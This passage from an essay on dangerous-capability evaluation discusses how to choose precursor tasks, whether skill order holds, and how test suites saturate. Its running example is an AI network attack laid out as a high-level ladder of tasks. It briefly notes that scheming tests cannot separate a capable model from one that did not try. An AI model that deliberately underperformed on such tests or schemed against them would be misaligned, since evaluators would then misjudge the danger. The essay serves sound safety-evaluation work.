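Zhu also withheld each of four benchmarks of professional or agentic work in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation. Three factors explained about 81%, but this small advantage disappeared with a different family of statistical models. A general index thus predicts performance on ordinary work-like tasks surprisingly well. However, none of these benchmarks measures a dangerous capability, and the other eleven always included some that resembled the one withheld.

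Some of the agreement arises because newer models are better at nearly everything, so any two tests on which models are improving will appear related. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half the variation in the first factor. When he removed the effect of date from every benchmark, the factor's share fell to 59.6%, though the estimate is so uncertain that the true change might be zero. An indicator that follows the target only because both rise each year adds no information beyond the release date. To be useful, it has to distinguish between models released at about the same time, since the developer wants to know which of them needs a closer look.

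### When training breaks the link

The correlation between two scores reflects how developers have trained models so far, and it can disappear if they start training specifically for one of the two skills. If a developer trains heavily on problems like those in the indicator task, or the test questions leak into the training data, the indicator score rises without a comparable rise in the target capability, causing a false alarm. Training aimed at the target capability is more dangerous. For instance, a developer might train a model on long chains of network operations to help companies test their defences. The model's ability to take over a network could rise sharply while its scores in mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed, and an alert based on those scores would not go off.

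Models already differ in this way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which rates each model's capability with a single number, notes that another analysis of nearly the same data found a second pattern of strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics, typical of Anthropic's Claude models. Two models with the same overall rating could therefore differ considerably in a field that depends on code. Ruan and colleagues found similar exceptions in the Phi models, trained largely on artificially generated text, and the DeepSeek-Coder models, trained mainly on code. Both began to benefit from step-by-step prompting earlier than other families, but their gains grew more slowly with scale.

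Ruan and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not account for leaked test questions and that they mostly studied models with simple prompting. They left fine-tuning and heavy computation at inference to later work. These are among the main ways developers now improve their models, so the relations found in 2024 need fresh evidence before anyone relies on them for safety. A smooth trend in an indicator also does not show the point at which a model becomes dangerous. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's conclusion that the growing length of cyber tasks does not show when models will reach specific capability thresholds.

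A necessary component is less vulnerable to targeted training than a correlated indicator. If taking over a network really requires control of a second machine, no training method can produce the first ability without the second. Training aimed at the target ability therefore can't cause a miss, although false alarms are still possible if a model is trained on the component itself. Protection against misses is the strongest reason to prefer a necessary component wherever the claim of necessity is sound.

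### Four candidates for the network attack

The table compares four possible precursors for the running example. The lead time for the expert-level exercises comes from AISI's results. The other entries are judgements about what to expect.

| Candidate | Type | Expected lead time | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain control of a second machine by any means | Necessary component | Long, perhaps too long to act on | Very few | Many, since one move is far easier than a whole attack |
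| Solve an expert-level single-skill exercise | Indicator, though it looks like a component | About a year at most in 2025–26 | Possible on badly kept networks | Fairly common, as with GLM-5.2 |
| Complete a harmless day-long administration job across several machines, including recovery from errors | Necessary component, unless software or a person does the planning | Probably short | Few, if the test includes the planning software an attacker could use | Common among models trained for office work |
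| Exceed a set score on a general index with extra weight on programming | Indicator | Unknown until some model has come close to the target | Likely after specialised cyber training | Likely for good programmers with little security skill |

The expert-level exercise is the easiest to misclassify. It looks like a necessary component because it tests a real hacking skill. Some ranges may require that skill, but a small company's network often doesn't. A developer who treats the exercise as necessary will read a failure as proof that the model is harmless, when it is only a sign that the model is weaker than the best.

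The second-machine test and the administration job are more useful together. Each will produce many false alarms alone, because a model may be able to hop between machines but not sustain an attack, or run an office network but not break into one. Requiring a model to pass both before triggering an alert removes many of these false alarms and adds few misses, since a model working alone would need both skills. The expert-level exercise should have its own alert, so that a pass leads to closer assessment even if the model has failed one of the other tests. The general index needs few enough resources to run on every saved version of a model and could help decide which versions get the full set of tests.

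### Testing the target itself

In its scheming tests, Apollo Research found that the precursors predicted the later results too poorly for high-stakes use. It advises evaluators to try building a test of the target capability before they settle for a precursor, though it says this isn't always possible. Such a test doesn't rely on the doubtful claim that the precursor is necessary for the capability, or on a fragile correlation between the two.

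AISI puts the price of one long run on a network-attack range at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so ten attempts cost less than $1,000. Experts have to build the range first, but they can reuse it for every new model. A developer that runs only single-skill exercises when a suitable range exists saves very little money and gives up the best evidence available.

Nobody can directly test a model for biological weapons capabilities, so evaluators have to use some kind of precursor task. Even where direct tests are possible, they can be hard to interpret. Apollo Research acknowledges that its scheming tests measure both a model's ability to scheme and its inclination to, so a low score might mean that a capable model didn't try.

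More generally, a direct test gives no advance notice. Until a model passes, the failures may look the same whether the next model will succeed or success is ten models away. To anticipate the capability, a developer needs precursor tasks, or at least a way to measure how far models get before they fail.

Whether a task is a direct test or a precursor also depends on the target danger. "The Last Ones" is close to a direct test of an attack on a poorly defended network, but only a precursor task for an attack on a company with active defenders. AISI is planning ranges with monitoring and real-time response for the latter. Apollo's advice is sound for any danger that evaluators can safely simulate, as long as they continue to use precursors for the next level of danger.

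### Criteria for choosing a precursor

A developer comparing candidates can ask the following:

1. **Is the task a necessary component or an indicator, and for whom?** The answer should specify whether the model acts alone, with tools or with a human partner. A task that fails as a necessary component may still be a good indicator, but its failures then prove much less.
2. **Can anyone find a way around it?** Specialists who did not design the task should look for the easiest route to the target that avoids the skill. If they find one, the developer should define the component more broadly or add a test for the other route.
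3. **Do today's models differ on it?** If every model passes, the alert has already gone off. If every model scores zero, including the strongest, the task may be as hard as the target or depend on some odd insight.
4. **Does it test the skill without much else?** The email task failed here, because the model first had to suspect a hidden filter.
5. **Does an indicator add anything to release date and general ability?** Zhu proposes a procedure for new benchmarks that a developer could adapt. It would remove the effect of release date from all the scores, and check whether the task still measures something distinct. It would then predict the results of models left out of the fitting, preferably on something close to the target such as a cyber range, and see whether the task improves on a simple average of other benchmarks.
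6. **Has anyone trained for it?** The developer should keep indicator tasks private and out of the training data. It should also re-examine the correlation whenever a model has had special training in the target field.
7. **Is there time to act after a pass?** A component that arrives last gives the most accurate alert and may leave no time to respond. If it does, the developer needs an earlier component as well, and has to accept more false alarms from it.

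## Whether models acquire easier skills before harder ones

A precursor task gives early warning only if models pass it before they acquire the target capability. This ordering assumption sounds almost too obvious to test, since people usually learn easier things first. But it combines three claims, and evidence for one often passes for evidence for the others:

1. On average, models pass harder tasks less often than easier ones.
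2. Every model that passes the hard task also passes the easy one.
3. The first model to pass the easy task appears before the first model to pass the hard one.

When a model fails a precursor task, a developer needs the second claim to conclude that the model is harmless today. Concluding that there is still time to prepare requires the third claim and a long enough gap. The first claim doesn't establish either conclusion.

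Either of the second and third claims can also be true without the other. Even if the second held without exception, one new model might be the first to pass both tasks, and the developer would get no notice. The third would hold without the second if a model first passed the easy task in 2024, and the first model to pass the hard task, in 2026, failed the easy one.

### How well task length predicts success

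METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, and the longest takes about 30 hours. Professionals spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 timed attempts. The team then ran 12 leading models, from GPT-2 to o3, about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to each model's results:

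$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve as in the forecasting formula of Ruan and colleagues. The number $h$ is the model's *time horizon*, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success, and $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

Task length predicts models' average success well. When Kwa and colleagues averaged the results on each task over all the models, the logarithm of the task's length explained about 80% of the variation in these averages. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) measured length instead by the number of steps in a reference solution and found the same tendency. Success fell with length in 45 of the 48 combinations of eight models and six task families.

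Longer tasks are probably harder partly because each additional step is another chance to make a mistake. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge et al., 2025) lengthened logic problems without making any single step harder. In one version of the test, OpenAI's o1 solved all of the shorter problems but only 35% of the longest, where guessing would have scored 25%.

The 80% figure makes the measure look slightly better than it is. The longest tasks in METR's collection take about 100,000 times as long as the shortest, and almost any sensible measure of difficulty would separate them. Within a narrower range, length is a much weaker guide, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for models. For example, the critique *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded almost 60% of the time on tasks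 of one to two hours and never on tasks of two to four hours. The fitted curve put its time horizon at 59 minutes, which matches neither result.

The human times are also uncertain. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The factor is four where METR used an estimate instead of a timing. Estimates are common among the longest tasks, which matter most for dangerous capabilities. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that people had completed timed attempts at only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

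The curve also fits badly at the easy end, where models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. To see how much this matters, METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the original failures had flattened the curve and raised its predictions for very long tasks. Those failures are also direct evidence against the second claim.

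### Counting violations with a Guttman scale

In measurement theory, a set of tasks that obeys the second claim is a *Guttman scale*, named after the sociologist Louis Guttman. Anyone who passes a harder task on the scale also passes all the easier ones. If the tasks are ordered from easiest to hardest, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, each test-taker's results are a run of ones followed by a run of zeros, which *On the Structure of Ordered Latent Trait Models* (2019) writes as (1, …, 1, 0, …, 0).

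The table below applies this to the network attack, using invented results for six models. A violation is a pair of tasks where a model fails the easier task and passes the harder one.

| Model | Easy exercise | Medium exercise | Expert exercise | Network takeover | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
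| E | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Four tasks make six pairs, so the six models provide 36 pairs, of which three are violations. The 92% without violations is weak evidence of order, because in most pairs the model failed the harder task, which rules out a violation. The models that matter for safety are E and F, the two that can take over the network. One of them failed the expert exercise, so a developer who relied on that exercise would have missed it. Model D has more violations than E, but they would not affect an alert based on the expert exercise, because D passed it.

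An overall measure of orderliness can be high even when the result for the precursor and target tasks is poor, so a developer should report how many models passed the target task and what share of them failed the precursor. If no model has passed the target task yet, the table provides no evidence on whether models acquire the precursor skill first.

Evaluators could also choose precursor tasks because the tasks form a scale. *MOOCs Meet Measurement Theory* (2015) used an algorithm to find topics in online courses on which students' results fitted a Guttman scale. For one course, the algorithm's difficulty ranking had a correlation of 0.8 with the course coordinator's. But if tasks chosen this way form a perfect scale among existing models, that may be partly because of the selection, and the next model may not fit the scale.

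### Do models still fail easy tasks?

The best-known evidence against the second claim concerns models from 2020 to 2023. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and reworking text. They used a survey of human participants to score the difficulty of every question from 0 to 100, roughly the percentage of people expected to fail it.

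Zhou and colleagues found that models did worse on questions that people find hard, in line with the first claim. But they rarely found a range of easy questions that a model answered without mistakes. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct even at the lowest difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, and not clearly on easy ones, although in science it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. The study left out models that use tools or elaborate reasoning, and most of its participants were not experts.

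Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, tested the second claim more directly. They built pairs of questions, one strictly harder than the other, and measured how often models that solved the harder question also solved the easier one. GPT-4 was the most consistent, at 92.2%. Its remaining failures had causes such as irrelevant information in the question or a misreading of it. Stronger models were generally more consistent, with some exceptions.

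Newer models still fail easy tasks. Malek and colleagues took 97 well-known puzzles and changed a few words in each so that the answer became obvious. One puzzle asks whether chameleons of three colours can all end up the same colour if, whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third. With 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons this is impossible, and proving it takes some thought. The altered version has 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons, which can pair off and all turn maroon.

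| Model | Original puzzles solved | Trivial versions solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |

The models often gave the memorized solution to the famous puzzle. When Malek and colleagues kept the logic of the trivial versions but changed the setting, every model they tested did better. On the 64 puzzles in this comparison, o3 solved 73% of the originals, 75% of the trivial versions and 80% of the reworded trivial versions. Much of the models' apparent tendency to fail easier puzzles while solving harder ones therefore came from the wording, and the most capable model showed this tendency least. An evaluator who makes a precursor task by lightly editing a famous hard problem would probably get the same misleading failures.

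Tests from 2026 have found wider gaps, but mostly between different kinds of skill. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave leading models 85 visual problems, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 solved nine of the problems and Claude Fable 5 solved three. Both models can write complicated software, so these results would badly mislead a developer who had chosen counting loops as a precursor for network attacks because children can do it. The results are only weak evidence against a precursor that resembles the attack, since an attacker working through a command line doesn't need to count loops.

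For precursors, it is better to compare tasks in the same field. Kwa and colleagues found that models tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of software engineering in unfamiliar code, found a correlation of only 0.42 between the scores of two of the strongest recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The two differed by 40 percentage points or more on 14 tasks, with Claude ahead on eight and GPT on six, so a single order of difficulty cannot describe both models.

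Part of the drop from 0.73 to 0.42 probably comes from the difference in tasks. METR's tasks range in length from seconds to days, so all models get the same results on the shortest and longest ones, whereas the newer benchmark contains only demanding tasks. But when a precursor is close to the target capability, a developer is also comparing demanding tasks of roughly similar difficulty.

Strong models may also differ more than weak ones in which questions they fail. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) gave 12 models commonsense questions containing traps and used item-response analysis, which infers how hard each question is from how the models answered it. After adjusting for overall ability, it found that the five pairs of models with the most similar failures all came from a group of weaker models, while Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs. This is only one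 strong model on one test, but if it is typical, the order of skill difficulty among older and weaker models is poor evidence about the order for the next leading model.

### The order in which skills appear

Models acquire most of their basic skills in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed this process in models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They tested about 20 versions of each model, which its developers had saved during training and published.

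Liu and colleagues used 91 tasks. Of these, 53 were simple, such as turning a verb into its -ing form or writing a word in capitals. The other 38 were composites that chained simple operations, such as turning "write" into "WRITING". The researchers counted a skill as acquired when accuracy first exceeded a fixed threshold, set at 80% in the main comparison.

The models acquired skills in a similar order. Across 45 pairs of models, the correlation between the two orders ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. Copying text came first, and multi-step arithmetic and more complicated reasoning came late. The order was broadly similar even between models trained mostly on code and models trained mostly on ordinary text. This is the best evidence for the third claim because it covers many skills over time and doesn't rely on a few releases.

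The agreement depended on using a fixed threshold. When Liu and colleagues instead counted a skill as acquired once a model reached a given fraction of its own best score, the correlations fell substantially. The researchers suggest that a weak model can get close to its low best score early without being good at the task. An alert threshold should therefore be an absolute score.

The results for composites are less reassuring. In 54 of the 76 cases that Liu and colleagues report, models learned the composite no earlier than its components. In 19 they learned it before one component, and in 3 before both. The expected order therefore failed in 29% of the cases, even though the researchers had built the composites themselves and knew exactly which skills they combined. All three complete reversals involved the task of giving a word's first letter, which suggests that something about that test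 was harder than the skill it was supposed to isolate. Apollo Research had similar trouble with some of its scheming precursors.

"No earlier" includes ties, so the rule would count a component and its composite as appearing in the expected order even if both first appeared in the same saved version. This could happen because tests came only every 20 billion words or word fragments of training, and it would give a developer no lead time.

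Knowing when a model learns the component skills is not enough to predict when it will learn a composite task. Liu and colleagues predicted each composite's learning curve from tasks with similar internal representations in the model. Their predictions were off by an average of about 11 percentage points when they used both simple tasks and other composites, and about 24 points when they used only simple tasks. The ability to combine skills seems to develop partly independently of the skills themselves. The difference between single exercises and whole networks in AISI's cyber tests also suggested this.

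A model may even learn a composite skill with only a patchy version of the component. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) trained small networks on an artificial task with two known layers, in which the upper layer depended on sums computed in the lower one. On ordinary inputs, the networks were more than thirty times as accurate as the standard the experimenters had set. On specially constructed inputs, they made large errors, partly because they computed these sums only approximately. A model could therefore fail a strict test of the component and still do the composite task well enough in practice to be dangerous.

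Theories of how models learn differ on how much later harder skills appear than easier ones. In one theory, which Liu and colleagues build on, a model learns many separate skills, each fairly suddenly, in the order that most improves its predictions. This would explain why overall progress looks smooth while individual abilities appear abruptly. Arora and Goyal proposed in 2023 that models become competent at combinations of skills at the same rate as at the individual skills. If this is true of dangerous combinations, the component skills would give little warning. Liu and colleagues mostly found that models learned combinations later than their components, but they tested only tasks like capitalising a verb.

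Sudden gains also occur between finished models. Claude Opus 4.5 never succeeded at one of METR's eight-hour AI research tasks, and its successor, Opus 4.6, succeeded every time. On another task, which involved finding a formula to fit data, the success rate rose from 0% to 83%. Some such jumps come only from how evaluators score the task, but a developer waiting for the first occasional success would still have had no warning from the task itself. METR notes that Opus 4.6 seems especially good at optimisation problems, and that Anthropic denied training on any of the public tasks.

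### What could change the order

The results on skill acquisition come from pretraining, but developers now do much more training afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best where a computer can check the answer. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that training therefore favours skills such as coding and that dangerous capabilities will emerge unevenly across fields. Such training can raise the target capability while the precursor score lags, as with the indicator tasks discussed earlier.

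It is less clear that training on hard problems damages performance on easier problems of the same kind. Zhou and colleagues suspected that models kept failing easy questions partly because their training included many difficult examples, but they did not test this. Yang and colleagues tested hard examples, both in fine-tuning and in the prompt, and found that they made models more consistent. The danger seems greatest when the precursor and the target differ in form, so that training for one doesn't exercise the other.

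Giving a model tools can suddenly change which tasks are harder for it. For a model that can run code, 50-digit addition is no harder than three-digit addition. Ready-made security tools can likewise change which steps of an attack are harder, so evaluators should give the model the same tools in the precursor test and the target test.

Extra computing time also helps with some tasks more than others. It helps most when a model can produce many candidate answers and recognise a good one. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of Dutch word puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort setting solved 72.5% of the puzzles that all three human judgments had got wrong. *The Shared Word* found no single cause, but suggests that the model was better at generating and judging possible answers. By contrast, models failed the visual problems in *An Exam for Active Observers* even at their highest effort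 settings. More computing time could therefore let a model succeed at a hard but checkable target task while it still fails a supposedly easier precursor.

The assumed order of skills was often wrong from the start, because people based it on what they themselves find difficult. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that in puzzles with rules about letters, models missed words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time, although people find them easy. Familiarity can also matter more than intellectual difficulty. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) gave models 80 programming problems at four levels of difficulty. The best models solved all of them in Python, including the 20 hardest. In the most tractable of the obscure programming languages tested, the best result was nine problems (11.2%), so even the best model must have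 failed at least 11 of the 20 easiest.

How long a task takes a person also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it, and that the models' results fit the contractors' times. A network administrator's sense of which jobs are quick may likewise be a poor guide to which ones a model can do easily on an unfamiliar network.

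### Where the order holds best and worst

The assumption that models acquire easier skills first is most reliable for averages over many tasks of the same kind that differ greatly in difficulty. It is least reliable for comparisons between single tasks of similar difficulty or between different fields, and for tasks that seem easy only because people find them easy. Precursors close to the target capability are the most informative about danger, but they are also the most likely to be acquired out of order.

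METR's curve allows a rough calculation of this trade-off. Kwa and colleagues found that the length of task a model completes 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the length it completes half the time. A factor of five makes $\beta$ about 0.86. Suppose a model has just reached a 50% chance at the target task. If the precursor is $k$ times shorter, the model's chance of failing it on a single attempt is

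$$\frac{1}{1 + k^{\beta}}$$

The table combines this with AISI's two doubling times for cyber tasks, 4.7 and 8 months.

| Precursor compared with target | Chance that the capable model fails it | Lead time at the faster pace | Lead time at the slower pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times shorter | 23% | 9 months | 16 months |
| 10 times shorter | 12% | 16 months | 27 months |
| 100 times shorter | 2% | 31 months | 53 months |

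The figures are illustrative, because the curve comes from software tasks and the rates of progress come from cyber tasks. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates human times from models' results, found a factor of three instead of five, which would reduce the 23% in the first row to about 15%. But models fail very easy tasks more often than the curve predicts, so the 2% is probably too optimistic. Repeating each test would remove failures due to bad luck, but not failures on tasks that a particular model always gets wrong.

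A developer can make a close precursor more reliable as a warning by using several tasks. If a dangerous model has a 23% chance of failing each of five tasks, an alert that requires at least three passes would miss the model about 8% of the time, while one that requires all five would miss it 73% of the time. These figures assume that failures are independent, which they won't be if the tasks share an awkward format or depend on the same weak skill. Tasks that differ in format and in how they can be solved are therefore better than more versions of one exercise.

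Another approach is to measure difficulty on several scales instead of one. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates each question separately on scales such as how much knowledge of natural science it demands. It fits a success curve for each scale and defines a model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time, provided the other demands are lower. A model can then be strong on one scale and weak on another without violating the assumed order. For a network attack, an evaluator could rate both the precursors and the target on planning, security knowledge and recovery from errors, and look for the scale on which the leading models still fall short. The ordering assumption then has to hold only within each scale, where the evidence for it is strongest, but the evaluator also has to know which demands the attack makes.

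## Building a graded set of tasks that does not saturate

A single precursor task can give only one warning. A graded set of tasks, from easy exercises to something close to the target capability, shows how far the best models have come. But once models pass nearly all of the tasks, the set is saturated, and a model that has just mastered the hardest tasks scores about the same as one that is far more capable.

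### Spacing the levels

Evaluators can space tasks by how long they take a skilled person or by how hard experts judge them to be. Expert ratings are quicker to collect, and AISI uses them to sort its cyber exercises into four grades. But ratings only put tasks in order, while human times also give a rough idea of how large each step is. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR took its human times from a very small and biased sample of people.

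A single existing collection of tasks may not cover the whole range of difficulty. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody had built a test both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Kwa and colleagues therefore combined three collections. One has 66 single-step tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, and another has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

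METR's success curve suggests how far apart the levels should be. Suppose each level takes people four times as long as the one below. A model that solves half the tasks at one level should then solve about 77% one level down, 23% one level up and 8% two levels up, so several levels provide information at once. With steps of a hundredfold, the same model would solve about 98% one level down and 2% one level up, and evaluators would see very little change as it improved from one level to the next.

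A fourfold ladder for the network attack might look like this. The 20-hour figure is AISI's estimate for "The Last Ones", and the other times are illustrative.

| Level | Expert's time | Task | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | Spot the vulnerable program in a scan of one machine | Screening |
| 2 | 20 minutes | Exploit a well-known flaw with ready-made tools | Screening |
| 3 | 80 minutes | Steal a password and use it to enter a second machine | Tracking progress |
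| 4 | 5 hours | Move through several machines to a protected one | Tracking progress |
| 5 | 20 hours | Take over an undefended company network | Close to the target |
| 6 | 80 hours | Take over a similar network with active defenders | Room above the best models |

The length of upper-level tasks has to come from steps that depend on one another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A genuinely long task is more like debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

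Each level also needs several different tasks, because repeated runs of one task mostly show how well a model does on that task. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If other models behave similarly, a score of 50% on five tasks is compatible with a true success rate from about 13% to 87%. With 20 tasks, the range narrows to roughly 31% to 69%.

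Some of the tasks should stay private so that developers cannot train on them, even by accident. Marcus's largely critical essay *The latest AI scaling graph* praises METR for leaving most of its problems unpublished. In a call for proposals that closed in April 2025, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked evaluators to measure the difference between scores on public and private tasks. If a model does much better on the public ones, it has probably seen them or something very like them. But privacy means that outsiders can inspect only the published examples, and that METR can test an open-weight model only through a hosting company that retains none of the data.

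### Cheap tests that trigger expensive ones

The lowest levels can spare a developer most of the work of testing. METR's template for developers behind the frontier starts with public benchmarks in general knowledge, mathematics and programming, and adds others related to weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. The developer sets a maximum score for each. METR leaves the numbers blank, but advises setting them conservatively below the scores of the best models of early 2024 and, for the dangerous fields, well below those of human experts too.

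A model counts as behind the frontier only if it stays under all of these limits and has had no special training on chemical or biological data. If it exceeds any limit, the fuller tests begin. Evaluators then look for tasks that a dangerous model would need to be able to do, and try hard to get the model to do them, using fine-tuning, better tools and teams of agents. They repeat this whenever effective compute has grown fourfold, and at least every six months. The developer also forecasts how much more computing power would take its models over the limits, so it should be able to anticipate the fuller tests.

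Letting any one score trigger further testing will cause false alarms, but each only adds a round of testing. The greater risk is that a model does badly on the cheap tests but would do well on the expensive ones. METR calls simple benchmarks an approximate proxy, and Open Philanthropy listed as an open question how strongly simple measures are related to complex abilities.

The template's reference scores show that the best models were already close to human experts on some inexpensive tests. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, human experts scored 79%, GPT-4o 57.4% and o1-preview 73.1%. On BioLP-Bench, another test of laboratory protocols, the average expert scored 38.4%, GPT-4o 20% and o1 33%. These tests can still distinguish weak models from strong ones, but a developer near the frontier would learn very little from them.

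### Different tasks, or one task with fewer hints

Evaluators can also make several levels out of one exercise by varying how much help they give. For the company network exercise, the easiest version might list all nine milestones and name a method for each. The next would list only the milestones, the third would give only the first milestone, and the hardest would give no help. The model's score is the least help it needs to succeed.

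A ladder of different tasks measures how demanding a task the model can complete alone, while a ladder of hints measures how much help it needs from someone else on a single task. For misuse, the amount of help needed is close to what matters. If a model can take over the network once it has a list of milestones that any security student could write, then a student with the model is already dangerous. Success with hints is much weaker evidence of danger from a model acting on its own.

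Hints also save money, since one expensive simulated network yields four or five difficulty levels. But they tend to give away the plan, and planning may be what the model lacks. GLM-5.2, for instance, did well on single exercises but stalled partway through the network. Open Philanthropy accepts separate subtasks to tell weak performers apart, but wants high scores to require that the model find the subtasks, work out how they relate and chain them together without supervision. When tasks are graded by hints, only the level with no hints meets this requirement.

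Varying the hints on a single exercise has practical weaknesses too. The hints favour one approach and may distract a model that has found another. Because every level uses the same exercise, an incidental obstacle such as a faulty tool can spoil the results at every level, and so can a leak. If a model succeeds without hints, all the levels saturate at once. Using a different task for each level avoids most of these problems, but the tasks take more work to build. They also differ in both subject and difficulty, so a model that fails at the next level may only be weak in that subject.

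METR also uses an intermediate approach. Marcus describes one of its programming tasks, matching payments across currencies and time zones, which comes in versions of increasing scope. The hardest version includes all the time-zone rules and has a recorded expert time of 23 hours and 37 minutes. The easier versions remove part of the work without telling the model how to do the rest. Most suites seem better built from different tasks, with hinted versions of the few exercises that are too expensive to build many of. Evaluators should report the hinted results separately, because a success with help at level 5 is not equivalent to an unaided success at level 4.

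### How METR's suite ran out of hard tasks

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This narrowed the uncertainty for the strongest models only briefly. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, attributes the width of the interval to near-saturation and adds that the suite has few long tasks. The model's successes help establish the lower end of such an interval, but finding the upper end requires tasks that it fails. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest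 tasks METR had, which made an upper limit hard to find.

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long, far too few to estimate a success rate at that length, let alone compare strong models.

For an alert, the width of the interval matters more than the best estimate. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the lower end, a gap of over a year of progress at one doubling every four months. If a developer had set its alert threshold at 24 hours, the best estimate of 12 hours would not have triggered the alert, even though the model could have been nearly six months of progress past the threshold. It is safer to trigger the alert once the suite can no longer show that the model is below the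 threshold. Some of these alerts will be false alarms caused by a poor suite rather than a strong model, but they give the developer a reason to improve the suite.

### Two meanings of saturation

Biology and cyber suites also became too easy for the best models. By early 2025, Open Philanthropy described LAB-Bench, the collection of biology tests that includes ProtocolQA, as saturated or nearly so. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten human performance in two of its five categories. In AISI's cyber suite, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, according to Help Net Security, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. AISI said that without the limit, the models would succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon reliably. Much of the suite's remaining difficulty therefore came from the limit, which an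 attacker with money to spend could ignore.

If the tests were meant for screening, saturation is useful because it shows when fuller testing becomes necessary. Once models match experts on questions about laboratory protocols, the developer knows that it needs the fuller tests.

When a model saturates the top level, the developer can no longer estimate how much of the safety buffer is left, because the next model could be slightly better or several times better and get the same score. The score doesn't show whether the model is safe or dangerous. A perfect score on LAB-Bench, for example, would show that a model knows laboratory protocols, but not that it could guide an amateur through making a weapon. Open Philanthropy wanted to fund tests on which a high score would be strong evidence of danger, because so many existing tests could only provide reassurance, and only while models scored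 poorly on them.

### Adding difficulty, and what it costs

The most direct response to saturation is to write harder tasks. Open Philanthropy expected to pay $200,000 to $5 million for evaluation projects lasting six months to two years. Running a finished suite usually takes METR at least a week or two per model, including six attempts at every task and checks for cheating and for attempts that ran out of tokens.

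METR's own replacement came on 20 November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the time-horizon results. METR had called the old suite nearly saturated about nine months earlier, a gap of more than two doublings at the four-month pace. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of the new tasks would, by METR's estimate, take people far longer than anything in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a working week. If that second-hand figure is right, METR's chart can again include models that the old suite could not measure.

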